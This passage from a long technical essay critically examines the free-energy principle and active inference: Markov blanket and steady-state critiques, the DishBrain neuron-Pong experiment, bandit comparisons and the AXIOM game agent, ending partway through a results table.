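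By the end of 2020, some of the theory's founders were also willing to start from a divergence. *Action and Perception as Divergence Minimization* (Hafner, Ortega and colleagues, 2020), which Parr and Friston co-wrote, describes agents that minimise the divergence between the world and a target distribution. An agent uses perception to fit its beliefs to the world and action to fit the world to its beliefs. If the target is expressive enough, the agent seeks out future inputs that give it more information about what it represents. Exploration therefore follows from the objective, as it does from the free energy of the expected future. But minimising the divergence is a starting assumption, and nobody has derived it from the claim that living things keep their free energy low.

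### Curiosity as a prior

Another answer is to put the drive to explore into the generative model. *From pixels to planning* (2024) says that planning emerges when an agent's priors favour those paths under its control that minimise expected free energy. On this account, an agent chooses informative plans because it starts out believing that it is the kind of agent that chooses them.

*Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2025) develops the idea with priors for both preferences and exploration, and claims to make the theory consistent with the free-energy principle again. Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026), in a paper with the same title, show that with suitably chosen "epistemic priors", ordinary variational free energy splits into expected free energy plus a complexity term. An agent can therefore plan with the same kind of inference it uses to perceive.

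A simplified version shows how a prior can do this. The free energy of the future, built from preferred observations, was 1.10 for both looking and staying, so an agent with equal priors on the two plans would look half the time. If each plan instead has a prior weight of exp(information gain), looking gets a weight of 2 and staying a weight of 1. The agent then looks two-thirds of the time, as it would under expected free energy.

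This is a good answer to the complaint that perception and planning need different objectives, and it lets engineers use existing inference algorithms for both. But it may not count as a derivation. A prior usually records what an agent believed before seeing the evidence, whereas this one depends on how much the agent expects to learn, and the modeller chose it to produce exploration. If the weight were exp(−information gain) instead, the same agent would look only one time in three. It would still be minimising variational free energy, so the free-energy principle gives no reason to prefer the agent that explores more.

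## Is the principle a theorem? Markov blankets and steady states

Byrnes compared the free-energy principle to Fermat's Last Theorem and Noether's theorem, which have published proofs. A commenter under his post asked where to find the proof of the free-energy principle. The commenter had spent a good deal of time searching the primary sources for an exact statement followed by a proof, like the one a mathematical physics textbook gives for Noether's theorem, and hadn't found it. Some papers used heavy equations from physics, and one stated the principle mainly in words. The commenter asked what the principle was if it was unfalsifiable but not a mathematical truth.

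Byrnes and Leventov argued about whether the principle was useful, and both assumed it was true. At least one person who worked with Friston had doubts about its foundations. In the doctoral thesis *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* (2024), a mathematician recalls spending a year with Friston and realising that the principle was a physicist's intuition without rigorous underpinnings, though Friston had made considerable progress towards them. The mathematician then spent a doctorate trying to supply those underpinnings.

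Another commenter under Byrnes's post was most troubled by the assumption that the environment is in a steady state, one of several dozen assumptions behind the principle listed in a review by Millidge, Seth and Buckley. The commenter also believed that nobody had ever derived a Markov blanket for a physical system, even approximately.

### From random motion to beliefs

The version of the argument that critics have tested most closely comes from a 2013 paper by Friston, *Life as we know it*. It starts with a set of variables, x, that change according to a fixed rule plus random noise:

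dx/dt = f(x) + noise

Suppose the system settles into a steady state, so that each state has a fixed probability, p(x). For a suitable class of systems, one can then rewrite the rule in terms of surprise:

f(x) = (Q − Γ) ∇J(x), where J(x) = −ln p(x)

The gradient ∇J points in the direction in which surprise rises fastest. The Γ term moves the system downhill, towards more probable states, and offsets the scattering effect of the noise. The Q term moves it along lines of equal surprise. So a system in a steady state tends to drift back to the states it usually occupies, which is the core of the claim that things that persist avoid surprise.

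The next step is to sort the variables into external, sensory, active and internal ones. External variables cannot act directly on active or internal ones, and internal variables cannot act directly on sensory or external ones. Internal and external variables should also be independent given the present values of the sensory and active variables, which then form a Markov blanket.

Finally, one treats each internal state as encoding a belief, q, about the external variables. Free energy is the surprise of the internal and blanket states plus the KL divergence between q and the true distribution of the external variables. If the internal and active variables change in the direction that reduces free energy, the system behaves as if it were inferring the external variables. Friston called this the free energy lemma.

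In *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020) divided the 2013 argument into six steps and, for each step, looked for systems in which it fails. Their counterexamples are easy to check because they are linear, meaning that f(x) is a matrix multiplied by x, and one counterexample is enough to refute a claim about all systems.

### Why a barrier is not a blanket

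The 2013 argument assumes that a system has a Markov blanket if its inside and outside don't directly influence each other. Biehl and colleagues show that this condition is neither sufficient nor necessary for a Markov blanket.

Suppose a hot-water pipe runs through the wall between two rooms. The pipe warms both rooms, and neither room affects the other directly. If the pipe is cold now but was hot an hour ago, both rooms may still be warm. Someone who knows that the pipe is cold can still learn about one room by visiting the other, because the pipe's present temperature doesn't show how hot it was earlier.

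Suppose each temperature is measured as a deviation from its average, all three return to average at the same rate with equally strong noise, and the pipe heats each room with strength c. Once the pipe's temperature is known, the remaining correlation between the rooms is c²/(4 + c²). If c is 1, the rooms have a correlation of 0.33, and knowing the pipe's temperature lowers it only to 0.20. If c is 0.1, the remaining correlation is 0.0025, which is close enough to zero for most purposes.

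One of Biehl and colleagues' counterexamples has one variable of each of the four kinds. The inside and outside never act on each other directly, but they still have a correlation of 0.15 given both blanket variables. *Recurrent, nonequilibrium systems and the Markov blanket assumption* (Aguilera and Buckley, 2022) traces the intuition behind Markov blankets to networks without loops or time. A blanket can be identified from the diagram of such a network, but living things have loops and a history.

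In *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*, Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020) agreed with their critics that neither condition implies the other, and said that early accounts had not made the necessary assumptions explicit. They also warned that Friston's long 2019 treatment of the subject, which had not gone through external peer review, contained at least one technical error. But they maintained that the critics' observations did not refute the principle, because it applies only where both conditions hold.

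That is a legitimate repair, since mathematicians often save a theorem by adding the condition that a counterexample violates. But it also narrows the theorem. The principle was appealing because it covered anything that persists, and now a system's persistence is not enough for the principle to apply.

### A belief that never changes

Another example from Biehl and colleagues satisfies all the conditions but still poses a problem. Its four variables are arranged in a row, in the order external, sensory, active and internal. Each returns to zero at a rate of 1 and responds to its neighbours with a strength of one-half. There is no circulation, and the Markov blanket is exact. If the sensory variable has the value s, the external variable follows a bell curve with a mean of s/2 and a standard deviation of 1.

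Now suppose the internal variable encodes the same belief whatever happens, a bell curve with a mean of μ and a standard deviation of 1. The divergence between this belief and the truth is

KL = ½ (μ − s/2)²

Neither the active nor the internal variable appears in this formula, so free energy has the same slope as surprise in both of those directions, and both variables move downhill on free energy as the lemma requires. But the belief can be arbitrarily wrong. The divergence is 2 nats if μ is 0 and the sensory variable is 4, and 5,000 nats if μ is 100 and the sensory variable is 0.

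If the mean of the belief changed with the internal variable, the slope of the divergence would depend on the sensory reading s, so it could not be zero for every reading. In this system, the lemma therefore holds only if the internal variable has no effect on the mean of the belief it supposedly encodes. The internal variable does carry about 0.03 nats of information about the external one, compared with 0.24 for the sensory variable, but the lemma doesn't describe how that information is used.

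In his original proof, Friston argued that because the slopes of the divergence are zero, the divergence must be at its minimum, and so the belief must match the truth. Biehl and colleagues found two mistakes in this argument. First, if the slope is zero everywhere, the divergence is constant in those directions, and that constant can have any value. Second, even where a divergence has a minimum, the minimum is above zero if none of the available beliefs is correct.

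Friston and colleagues answered that the size of the divergence doesn't matter. If it is the same everywhere, free energy and surprise have the same slopes, so the system moves the same way whichever one it follows. They conceded that nothing guarantees a constant divergence. They are right about the motion, but the argument was supposed to show that the motion amounts to inference, and a system can move as if it held a belief without inferring anything.

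They offered another reading, which defines the belief as the true distribution of the external variables given the blanket, so the divergence is zero by definition. Biehl and colleagues had noted that the lemma becomes trivially true if the belief may depend on the blanket in this way. This reading applies to any system with a blanket, however little its internal variables have to do with the external ones.

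Friston's newer work attaches the belief to the most likely internal state for a given blanket state, rather than to the actual internal state. Biehl and colleagues call this a different proposal and say their technical critique does not apply to it. But they find it unclear why the belief should be credited to the inside rather than to the blanket itself, since the most likely internal state is calculated from the blanket.

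The row of four variables shows a further difficulty with the newer proposal. The most likely internal value is half the active variable, and the most likely external value is half the sensory variable. When the active variable is 2, the most likely internal value is 1, but the most likely external value is 1 if the sensory variable is 2 and −1 if it is −2. The most likely internal state therefore doesn't determine the most likely external state, so it can't encode a belief about the external state. A larger set of internal variables can avoid this problem because it can track both blanket variables.

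By the end of their reply, Friston and colleagues had also changed the principle's claim. They wrote that it is only that one can always interpret systems in a steady state as approximating approximate Bayesian inference, not that such systems minimise variational free energy. This is very different from the usual one-sentence summary of the principle.

### How many systems qualify

If the principle requires several conditions at once, how widely it applies depends on how many systems meet them all. In *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021) worked this out for linear systems whose parts influence each other weakly. They chose these systems because they are the simplest that can display the required dynamics and their equations have exact solutions. Beren Millidge, one of these critics, had also searched for a derivation of expected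 free energy.

The Markov blanket is the lesser problem. As with the pipe, weak links leave only a small correlation between inside and outside, about 0.005 when all the relevant links have a strength of 0.1. Aguilera and colleagues accept that a blanket can be a good approximation in such cases, although an exact blanket needs special wiring or link strengths that happen to combine in the right way.

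Circulation is harder to remove. The 2013 argument works only if the Q term vanishes between the four kinds of variable, because otherwise the internal variables don't simply move downhill on surprise. In a weakly linked system, circulation arises whenever one variable acts on another more strongly than the other acts back. A sensory variable can act on an internal one but not the reverse, so a link of strength 0.1 creates a circulation of 0.05, which can be removed only by cutting the link.

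Cutting every such link leaves a row like the one in Biehl and colleagues' example. The outside then affects the inside only through the sensory variables and then the active ones, as if a brain received signals from its eyes only through its muscles. Biehl and colleagues had already questioned whether the names "sensory" and "active" still make sense in such a system. Aguilera and colleagues add that living things depend on unequal exchanges with their surroundings to keep the inside different from the outside and to regulate the flow of matter and energy.

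Friston and colleagues had relaxed this requirement in 2020 by allowing circulation between external and sensory variables, and between internal and active ones. They thought such circulation might be common, and suggested eardrum vibration and the rhythm generators behind breathing as examples. This makes the theory more realistic, but Aguilera and colleagues could not see how the relaxed version connects with minimising free energy, and said it faces similar problems.

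Their results do not cover strongly linked or nonlinear systems, which include every real organism. They expect such systems to do worse, since stronger links add more terms that would have to cancel, but they leave the question to later work.

### The average of the motion

Aguilera and colleagues' other objection applies even to systems that satisfy the conditions. The derivation of behaviour from free energy relies on an average. For a given blanket state, it averages the change in the external variable over all the external states that might accompany that blanket state. It then treats this average flow as how the most likely external state changes over time.

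These are different quantities. Suppose, for example, that an external variable and a sensory variable each return to zero at a rate of 1 and respond to the other with a strength of one-half. When the sensory variable is 1, the most likely external value is 0.5. At that value the two influences on the external variable cancel, so its average flow is zero. But the sensory variable is falling at an average rate of 0.75, so the most likely external value is falling at 0.375.

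A defender could say that zero is the right answer, because free energy is already as low as it can be for that sensory reading. But then free energy doesn't explain the movement that follows.

With circulation, the average flow and the rate of change of the most likely value can even have opposite signs. Aguilera and colleagues describe a system of two variables that spirals in towards rest, although its average flow points away from rest. In one such system, the external variable responds to the sensory one with a strength of 2, and the sensory variable responds to the external one with a strength of −1. When the sensory variable is 1, the most likely external value is 0.2. The average flow is then +1.8, but the most likely value is falling at a rate of 0.24. The relaxed version of the principle allows this kind of circulation.

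Aguilera and colleagues also ran simulations with six variables and random links of strength 0.1. They compared the most likely external state with a variable driven by the average flow, and the two soon diverged. They diverged even with very little noise and an agent that only observed its environment, where the researchers had expected the closest match. To first order in the strength of the links, the two quantities agree only if there is no noise and the agent does not affect its environment.

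Friston and colleagues said in 2020 that the interpretation as inference emerges only on average, which they considered unremarkable. Neuroscientists, for example, average a brain's responses over many repetitions of a stimulus before interpreting them. Aguilera and colleagues compare the inference interpretation to saying that a population's actions maximise the number of genes it passes on. That may be true on average but reveal very little about what one animal will do, because its behaviour depends on its own history. They add that in systems like the spiral, the average flow doesn't even describe average behaviour correctly.

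Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, acknowledged that earlier papers were ambiguous about how the most likely state moves. They disputed other parts of the critique and argued that Aguilera and colleagues had misinterpreted how surprise and free energy, especially their slopes and minima, are related. They also credited the discussion that followed the critique with much of the field's progress in understanding what the principle covers, which suggests that the principle was not yet a theorem with a settled proof.

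### Steady states and whole histories

The commenter who objected to the steady state thought it conflicted with how nervous systems and brains emerge. Someone replied that the theory assumes a nonequilibrium steady state, not the heat death of the universe. A steady state can indeed be far from equilibrium. A candle flame, for example, keeps its shape for an hour while wax and air pass through it.

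However, the distinction doesn't help with things that develop. A child's height at four and at fourteen do not come from one unchanging distribution, and a mortal creature will die before it reaches a lasting steady state. Treating a healthy adult as roughly steady over a few weeks is a reasonable approximation for many purposes, but it leaves out the growth, learning and evolution that produced the adult.

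The path-based formulation that Friston and his colleagues published in 2022 does not require a steady state. It also helps with the problem of the pipe. Someone with a complete record of the pipe's temperature can learn nothing more about one room by observing the other, because everything the rooms have in common came from the pipe. More generally, if inside and outside do not act on each other directly, their histories are independent given the histories of the sensory and active variables, provided that the noise in each variable is independent and the two sides start out independent given the blanket. For paths, a barrier is therefore a blanket, which closes the gap that Biehl and colleagues found at this step.

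In exchange, the blanket is now a history instead of a present state. An organism does not store everything that has happened at its surface, so one still has to show that its internal variables keep the parts that matter for a belief about the outside. Proving that two histories are independent doesn't show this.

The commenter who asked for a textbook proof was asking about several statements at once. The 2013 lemma is false as Friston stated it. Versions with more assumptions may be true, but each covers fewer systems or makes a weaker claim about inference, so none proves that whatever persists minimises free energy.

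### If almost everything has a blanket

Another commenter responded to the doubt about physical systems by citing work that introduces a "blanket index", which measures how suitable it is to assume a Markov blanket in a given system. The commenter quoted Maxwell Ramstead's summary, which says that the probability of finding a blanket between subsets of a system approaches 1 as the number of variables grows, and that in the limit essentially all systems have one "in the appropriate sense".

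This result is compatible with that of Aguilera and colleagues, who found that few systems qualify, because they looked for exact blankets and also required the absence of circulation. A system can come very close to having a blanket and still have the wrong kind of circulation, or an average flow that points the wrong way. The blanket index therefore resolves the doubt about blankets but not the other problems with the argument.

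The result is also less impressive if many of the blankets are uninteresting. A pebble in Chile and a teapot in Norway are almost statistically independent, whatever else one knows. Nearly any set of variables is therefore an approximate blanket between them, including sets that nobody would call a boundary. Larger systems contain more such pairs.

Friston and colleagues define a thing by its Markov blanket. If almost every collection of variables has one, critics can't object that the principle applies to nothing, but the definition no longer distinguishes a cat from an arbitrary grouping, such as half a cat and part of a carpet. The LessWrong post *Understanding agency through Markov blankets* makes a similar point about rocks, which have fairly clear boundaries but are not agents.

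A definition that applies to almost everything can still be useful. Everything has a mass, and physicists still learn a lot by measuring it. One commenter on LessWrong defended Markov blankets along these lines, arguing that the statistics of an object's blanket define the object, rather than the mere fact that it has one. This is close to Beck's proposal for defining agents. But then the statistics have to distinguish the cat from the carpet, and the blanket only determines where to measure them.

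### Agents that move

Alignment researchers also want a mathematical account of boundaries, which might help to say what it would mean for an AI system to respect someone's boundaries. In *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, Andrew Critch proposed defining the boundary of a living system as an approximate, directed Markov blanket, with applications to AI safety in mind.

Abram Demski argues in *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets* (2023) that such approaches fail because agents move, an argument he credits to Sam Eisenstat. A Markov blanket is a fixed set of variables in a model. Suppose the variables describe what is at each place at each moment. A bacterium swims left if there is sugar on the left and right if there is sugar on the right. A boundary around the place on the left contains the bacterium in some cases and only water in others. A boundary around both places always contains the bacterium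 but also contains water, so no fixed boundary encloses the bacterium and nothing else in every case.

Observing which way the bacterium went doesn't help, because independence given a blanket is a property of the whole probability distribution before any variable's value is known. A model could instead include a variable for the bacterium itself, wherever it goes, but whoever builds that model has already picked out the bacterium and doesn't need a blanket to find it.

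According to *Criticism of Markov blankets as «boundaries» from Abram Demski*, Demski was mainly criticizing Critch's proposal, but he thought active inference makes the same mistake. The person who posted the conversation added that three other alignment researchers strongly disagreed with Demski.

A commenter named John then persuaded Demski that he had defined Markov blankets too narrowly. A blanket can be any random variable that makes two other groups of variables independent, even if it isn't a set of nodes in a causal diagram of the world. Demski gave the temperature and lighting at the surface of the skin as examples. They have definite values wherever the person is, though calculating them from a physical description of the world would be complicated. Demski marked his post "no longer endorsed" and later explained that he had wrongly assumed that a blanket must relate neatly to a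 causal model.

The same answer works for agents that exchange matter with their surroundings. A variable such as "the temperature of the skin" stays with a person who loses water or walks away, whereas a variable tied to particular molecules would leave with the water, and one tied to a particular place would stay behind. The philosopher Andy Clark, who is sympathetic to Friston, had already argued in *How to Knit Your Own Markov Blanket* that the boundaries of biological agents are neither unique nor stationary.

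But Demski pointed out that if the variables no longer belong to a causal model, a blanket may lack the causal properties that let us speak of inputs and outputs. Critch wanted those properties, and Friston's division of the blanket into sensory and active variables depends on them. John still thought that agent boundaries are basically Markov blankets, but agreed that the simplest version leaves out something about where the agent is.

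Demski denied that knowing the skin variables form a blanket would tell anyone where the skin is. He was right, but someone still has to decide which variables count as skin variables. This is easy for a person or a bacterium, because biologists already know what they are looking at. It is much harder when searching for unfamiliar agents in a physical description of the world, where a general definition would be most valuable.

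## Experiments with neurons and with artificial agents

Active inference could still prove useful by explaining experiments or producing good machines, whatever the status of the theorem behind it. Byrnes complained that free energy had never made it easier for him to discuss a claim about the brain. Leventov replied in *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle* by citing DishBrain, a system in which neurons growing on a chip play a version of the video game Pong. Other researchers have built active inference into software that drives a simulated car, gambles on slot machines or plays video games.

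A good score in such a test shows that the agent works, but not that minimising free energy is the reason, because another part of its design may explain the result. Even if minimising free energy does make the agent successful, brains may work differently.

### Neurons that play Pong

Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues (2022), in *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*, grew layers of roughly a million cells on chips covered with electrodes. The cells were cortical, some taken from mouse embryos and others grown from human stem cells. Eight electrodes sent pulses to the cells. The choice of electrode indicated where the ball was relative to the paddle, and the pulses sped up from 4 to 40 a second as the ball approached.

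The researchers also recorded activity in two "motor" regions of the culture. More activity in one moved the paddle up, and more in the other moved it down. They fixed this arbitrary layout in advance, so a culture could play well only if its activity adapted to it.

When the paddle hit the ball, all eight electrodes gave the same burst, at 100 pulses a second for a tenth of a second. When it missed, the culture received pulses at random places and times for four seconds. After a four-second pause, the ball restarted in a random direction. Kagan and colleagues reasoned from the free-energy principle that the neurons would change their activity to avoid unpredictable input. The random pulses came only after a miss, so the neurons could avoid them by hitting the ball.

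Kagan and colleagues ran 399 sessions of twenty minutes. In 239 of them, living cultures played the game. In the rest, the paddle's controller was a chip without cells, a culture given no information about the ball, or random noise in a computer. The main measure was average rally length, the number of hits before a miss, which they compared between the first five minutes and the last fifteen of each session.

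Only the cultures that were playing improved (mouse cells: t = 6.15, p ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁸; human cells: t = 10.44, p ≈ 4 × 10⁻¹⁹). In the last fifteen minutes, both the mouse and human cultures had longer rallies than all three controls. The human cells had begun the session significantly worse than the mouse cells and two of the controls, which accounts for part of their improvement. As the session went on, both kinds of culture also missed fewer serves and had more rallies of over three hits.

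### How well did they play?

The commenter who had proposed trusting Byrnes as the clearer writer was unimpressed by the paper's video and graphs. The later play in the video still looked poor, and some hits came off the edge of the paddle. The average rally seemed to be about one hit long. The paddle appeared to fill almost half the screen, so the commenter thought a player who had learned nothing would also average about one. The last fifteen minutes looked only very slightly better than the first five. The commenter concluded that, taken at face value, the experiment was a failure and the paper was "statistical spin".

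The estimate of chance performance is about right. A paddle that covers half the screen and moves at random will hit the ball half the time, so it averages one hit before each miss. To raise the average from 1 to 1.2, a player has to hit the ball 54.5% of the time instead of 50%, a difference too small to notice when watching a few minutes of Pong.

The cultures played badly and improved only a little, but the improvement could be real, because they did better than the controls, which show what happens without learning. The t-values also give an idea of how consistent the improvement was. If each t-value compares the two parts of the same session, dividing it by the square root of the number of sessions gives the average improvement in standard deviations, which is 0.89 for human cells and 0.61 for mouse cells. If the improvements also follow a bell curve, the cultures improved in about 81%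 of the human-cell sessions and 73% of the mouse-cell sessions.

The p-values make the evidence look stronger than it is. A value of 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ comes from treating the 138 human-cell sessions as independent, although they came from only 11 cultures. If one culture happened to have a favourable arrangement of cells, its dozen or so sessions would count as a dozen separate successes. However, Kagan and colleagues found no robust learning from one day to the next, so a later session is at least partly a new test.

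Byrnes suspected selective analysis, and the researchers had opportunities for it. They did not randomise the experiments or use a statistical calculation to set the number of sessions, and they chose the layout of the motor regions after pilot studies. During the pilots they found that their software sometimes registered its own electrical pulses as activity in the culture. They corrected this by ignoring the motor regions whenever the software sent a pulse.

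Other details count against the suspicion. Rally length also rose with time when the researchers fitted a line to the entire session, so a convenient choice of where to divide the session can't be the whole explanation. Cultures with more missed serves had fewer long rallies, which would be unexpected if they had simply kept the paddle in a corner. The noise-driven paddle moved more than the others but scored no better, so extra movement doesn't explain the gain. The researchers have published their raw data and code, so a sceptic could test other analyses.

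In the best-known published criticism, *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (2023), thirty scientists (Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues) objected to the claim that a layer of neurons had displayed "intelligent and sentient behavior". Leventov pointed to this response when the commenter questioned the experiment. He had not read it, but he said the critics did not seem to be calling the work a statistical failure.

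In their reply, *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience* (2023), Kagan, Razi and colleagues discuss wording, publicity and missing citations but mention no dispute over the measurements, which supports what he said. They say the 2022 paper used "sentience" in a deliberately modest sense, as part of a literature in which "surprise" and "belief" also have technical meanings. That paper defines a sentient system as one that is "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes. A thermostat that learns when people come home would arguably meet this definition. Kagan and colleagues admitted that their introduction left out some earlier work and suggested that future papers include glossaries.

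### Was it the unpredictability?

The cultures' improvement supports active inference only if they improved because the feedback for a miss was unpredictable. But that feedback also differed from the feedback for a hit in other ways. It lasted forty times as long, at twice the voltage and a twentieth of the pulse rate, and the game stopped for eight seconds. Kagan and colleagues chose the higher voltage because they expected it to force neurons to fire regardless of their state, which would disrupt the culture more. Any of these differences might have affected learning.

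A cleaner comparison would give every culture the same pulses after a miss, in a fixed order for some and a random order for others. If only the cultures given the random order learned, unpredictability would be the likely cause.

Kagan and colleagues ran a second experiment, in which they varied the feedback across 486 sessions. Some cultures received the original feedback. Others got no burst after a hit, and got silence after a miss for as long as the original feedback lasted. For the rest, a missed ball bounced off the wall behind the paddle and play continued. Only the cultures with the original feedback improved significantly over a session. Later in the session, they also had the longest rallies relative to their own resting performance, followed by the silent group.

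This shows that information about the ball wasn't enough and that the consequences of a miss mattered. But the silent group is awkward for the theory. A culture that receives no stimulation is in a dark room. If it acts to make its input predictable, it should have no reason to hit the ball, since a miss brings silence. Kagan and colleagues answer that a miss still leads to uncertainty, because the ball restarts in a random direction. This is true and fits the order of the three groups, but it requires the culture to take account of a serve that comes only after several seconds of perfectly predictable silence.

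They also tried to measure surprise inside the cultures. They divided the chip into 18 clusters of electrodes and calculated the entropy of the firing, a measure of its variability, in each tenth of a second. This entropy was lower during play than at rest, and it rose after the random pulses, as they had predicted. But it also rose after silence, and once they adjusted for the number of spikes, it was higher after silence than after the random pulses. If a rise in this entropy drove learning, the silent group should have learned at least as well as the group with random pulses.

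This entropy is also only a stand-in for surprise, since nobody has specified the generative model a culture is supposed to have. A neuron could fire irregularly in response to an input the culture expected. Kagan and colleagues call their results supportive but "not conclusive", and say future work should include a generative model. Without one, they could not calculate expected free energy, so the experiment doesn't test whether that quantity guides the paddle.

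Byrnes also argued that the DishBrain experiment no longer supports active inference if its defenders answer the dark-room problem by making surprise depend on an agent's preferences and prior beliefs. The experiment's prediction used surprise in the plainer sense of unpredictable input.

The formula for expected free energy supports his point. Suppose a hit always produces one pattern of pulses, a miss produces one of eight other patterns at random, and the agent has no preference among the nine. Preference fit contributes ln 9, or 2.20 nats, whether the agent hits or misses. The agent also learns nothing about any hidden state from the pulses, so there is no information gain to give it a reason to play.

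If the agent's preferences are about hidden states instead, and it is indifferent between having hit and having missed, the risk is the same for both. A miss now has an ambiguity of ln 8, or 2.08 nats, and a hit has none, so this agent tries to hit. One version of active inference therefore predicts the experiment's result, while another predicts that the neurons won't favour hits over misses. A modeller could make the second version predict the result by adding a preference for the burst that follows a hit, but then the learning would be explained by a goal rather than a dislike of surprise.

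### Explaining the culture without free energy

In the comments under his post, Leventov argued that DishBrain would be hard to explain without the theory because a uniform culture lacks the regions and pathways that a neuroscientist can refer to in a brain. He thought the only options left were to simulate every connection or to use a general theory of agents. Simulating every neuron had not worked even for the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons.

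The commenter asked what would happen if Byrnes replied that some property of the neurons implements reinforcement learning. Leventov accepted that one could describe the culture as a maximum entropy reinforcement learner. He said the two descriptions were indistinguishable at the scale of many cells, and that he preferred active inference for other reasons. That concession leaves unanswered Byrnes's challenge to give a case in which the theory makes something easier to understand than the alternatives do.

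The rules by which connections change also offer a level of explanation between single connections and a theory of agency. Kagan and colleagues mention one such rule themselves. High firing rates are known to strengthen synapses, so the regular burst after a hit may stabilise the culture's current connections, while the random pulses after a miss break connections up.

Random pulses could lengthen a culture's rallies even if nothing in the dish predicts the ball or prefers one outcome to another. The woodlice that Friston watched as a boy gather in the shade because they move faster in the sun. Suppose a culture similarly drifts between arrangements that play well and arrangements that play badly, and leaves the bad ones three times as fast because they produce more random pulses. It will spend three-quarters of its time in the good ones, so its rallies will get longer.

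Kagan and colleagues suggest that such changes in connections may be the mechanism behind the free-energy account. This may be true in the sense that a woodlouse "expects" shade. But to predict what would happen at a different voltage, or with a drug that blocks the strengthening of synapses, a researcher would use the account based on changes in connections rather than the free-energy account.

Other neuroscientists did not need active inference to expect the result. In October 2022 the Science Media Centre published a reaction from one who called the work "super cool" but not surprising, since neuronal networks learn by adapting to their input. The 2022 paper also cites a 2008 experiment in which Bakkum, Chao and Potter used patterned electrical stimulation to shape a cultured network's behaviour in a goal-directed task. Active inference did suggest a new training method, punishment by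 unpredictability, and it deserves some credit for that. It would deserve more if the cleaner comparison showed that unpredictability was what mattered.

Leventov was inconsistent about how strongly the experiment supports active inference. In his post he wrote that it looked like evidence, at least in neural tissue, for the step from the free-energy principle to active inference, which he otherwise found unconvincing. In the comments he said he had offered it only as a case where active inference was a natural first explanation, not as evidence for the theory, and he called the whole argument niche. The second position is easier to defend, because an experiment that fits active inference, reinforcement learning and a simple rule about synapses is weak evidence for any one of them.

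Even researchers who could explain the culture completely might learn little about the brain. Byrnes compared DishBrain to a dismantled car. Someone who connected a few engine parts on a workbench could learn how those parts behave, but not how the car steers. The researchers' own description of their system fits the comparison. The cells lay in a single layer, without the three-dimensional structure of a real cortex. They received a much coarser signal than even a simple animal gets from its senses, and they could sense the paddle's position only through the ball.

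A 2025 follow-up, *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures*, compares cultures in the DishBrain system with deep reinforcement learning, again using both mouse and human cells. The comparison can show whether neurons learn from fewer games than a particular program does, which is useful to know for computing with living cells, but it doesn't distinguish active inference from other accounts of how the neurons learn. Because the follow-up uses the same system, it is not an independent replication of the 2022 result.

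### A hill and two slot machines

Researchers don't have to guess at an artificial agent's generative model, because someone wrote it. The early showpiece was the car in the valley from *Reinforcement learning or active inference*, by Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel (2009). The car's engine is too weak to drive straight up the hill, so it must first back up the opposite slope to gather speed. The problem is a good test because an agent that heads straight for its goal will fail.

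The car succeeded, but as Sennesh objected, the researchers had taught it the route and then switched off its learning, so it did not discover for itself that it had to reverse. This is closer to copying a teacher than to learning by trial and error. The paper also predates the planning version of the theory, so the car's success is not evidence for or against expected free energy.

jamii had asked for tests on slot machines because they directly test the balance between exploring and exploiting. Marković and colleagues compared active inference with two leading bandit algorithms, Bayesian upper confidence bound and optimistic Thompson sampling. Active inference did not perform efficiently in the long run when the machines' payout rates stayed the same, but it did substantially better than both algorithms when the best machine changed from time to time.

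A small example makes both results plausible. Suppose a gambler knows that machine A pays out 60% of the time but considers every payout rate equally likely for machine B. He gives winning a preferred probability of 0.8 and picks the machine with the lower expected free energy. A scores 0.78. B scores 0.72, which is 0.92 for mismatch with his preferences minus 0.19 for what he would learn about its payout rate, so he tries B.

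If he loses, his estimate for B falls to one in three, its score rises to 1.01, and he returns to A. He learns nothing about B while playing A, so B's score never changes and he never tries it again. If B really pays 70% of the time, three gamblers in ten will give up the better machine for good after a single loss. An upper confidence bound algorithm avoids this because its bonus for a machine left unplayed grows with time, so it eventually tries that machine again.

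Suppose the casino replaces B while the gambler is playing A, and he hears about it. His experience with the old machine no longer applies, so B's score returns to 0.72 and he tries it. When machines keep changing, the gambler grows more uncertain about the ones he hasn't played recently, and a bonus that depends on uncertainty leads him to try them again at sensible times.

The answer to jamii's question is that expected free energy is one exploration rule among several, which does well in some conditions and badly in others. The theory doesn't fail, but it doesn't solve the problem of exploration either. The comparison also tests a particular choice of preferences and approximations, as Sennesh had warned any such test would.

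Millidge's larger agents resembled reinforcement learning systems and performed much like them, so it was unclear what the theory adds. An agent made of the same parts as its competitor can show that active inference works on harder problems, but an equal score gives engineers no reason to switch.

### Ten video games

The most ambitious of these tests is *AXIOM* (2025), from a group led by the AI company VERSES. Its agent learns to play simple video games from screen pixels, without using neural networks. Jeff Beck, who had defended the research programme in the comments on Byrnes's post, is among those thanked for discussions about its design.

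AXIOM begins with strong assumptions about what games are like. One part of the model sorts the pixels of each frame into objects with a position, colour and shape. Another groups the objects into types, so that what the agent learns about one ball applies to other balls. A third stores simple motions, such as falling or bouncing. A fourth learns to predict which motion an object will follow and what reward will come, given the object's surroundings and the player's action. When nothing in the model explains a new event, the agent adds a component. Every 500 frames, it tries merging components that seem to do the same job.

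The agent chooses its actions by simulating many possible futures and scoring them by expected free energy. The score's preference term depends on the predicted reward. Its information term measures how much the agent would learn about the rules in the fourth part of the model, rather than about the current state of the screen.

The researchers wrote ten games with the help of a language model and gave each agent 10,000 steps, far fewer than reinforcement learning systems usually get. They compared AXIOM with BBF, which learns the value of actions directly, and DreamerV3, which learns a model of the game. The table gives the average total reward over ten runs, where higher is better. It also includes a version of AXIOM that plans without the information term.

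| Game | AXIOM | AXIOM without information gain | BBF | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviate | −90 | −71 | −90 | −114 |
| Bounce | 27 | 8 | −1 | 14 |
| Cross | −68 | −7 | −48 | −27 |
| Drive | −49 | −32 | −37 | −45 |
| Explode | 180 | 190 | 101 | 35 |
| Fruits | 182 | 200 | 86 | 60 |
| Gold | 190 | 207 | −26 | −21 |
| Hunt | 206 | 216 | 4 | 6 |
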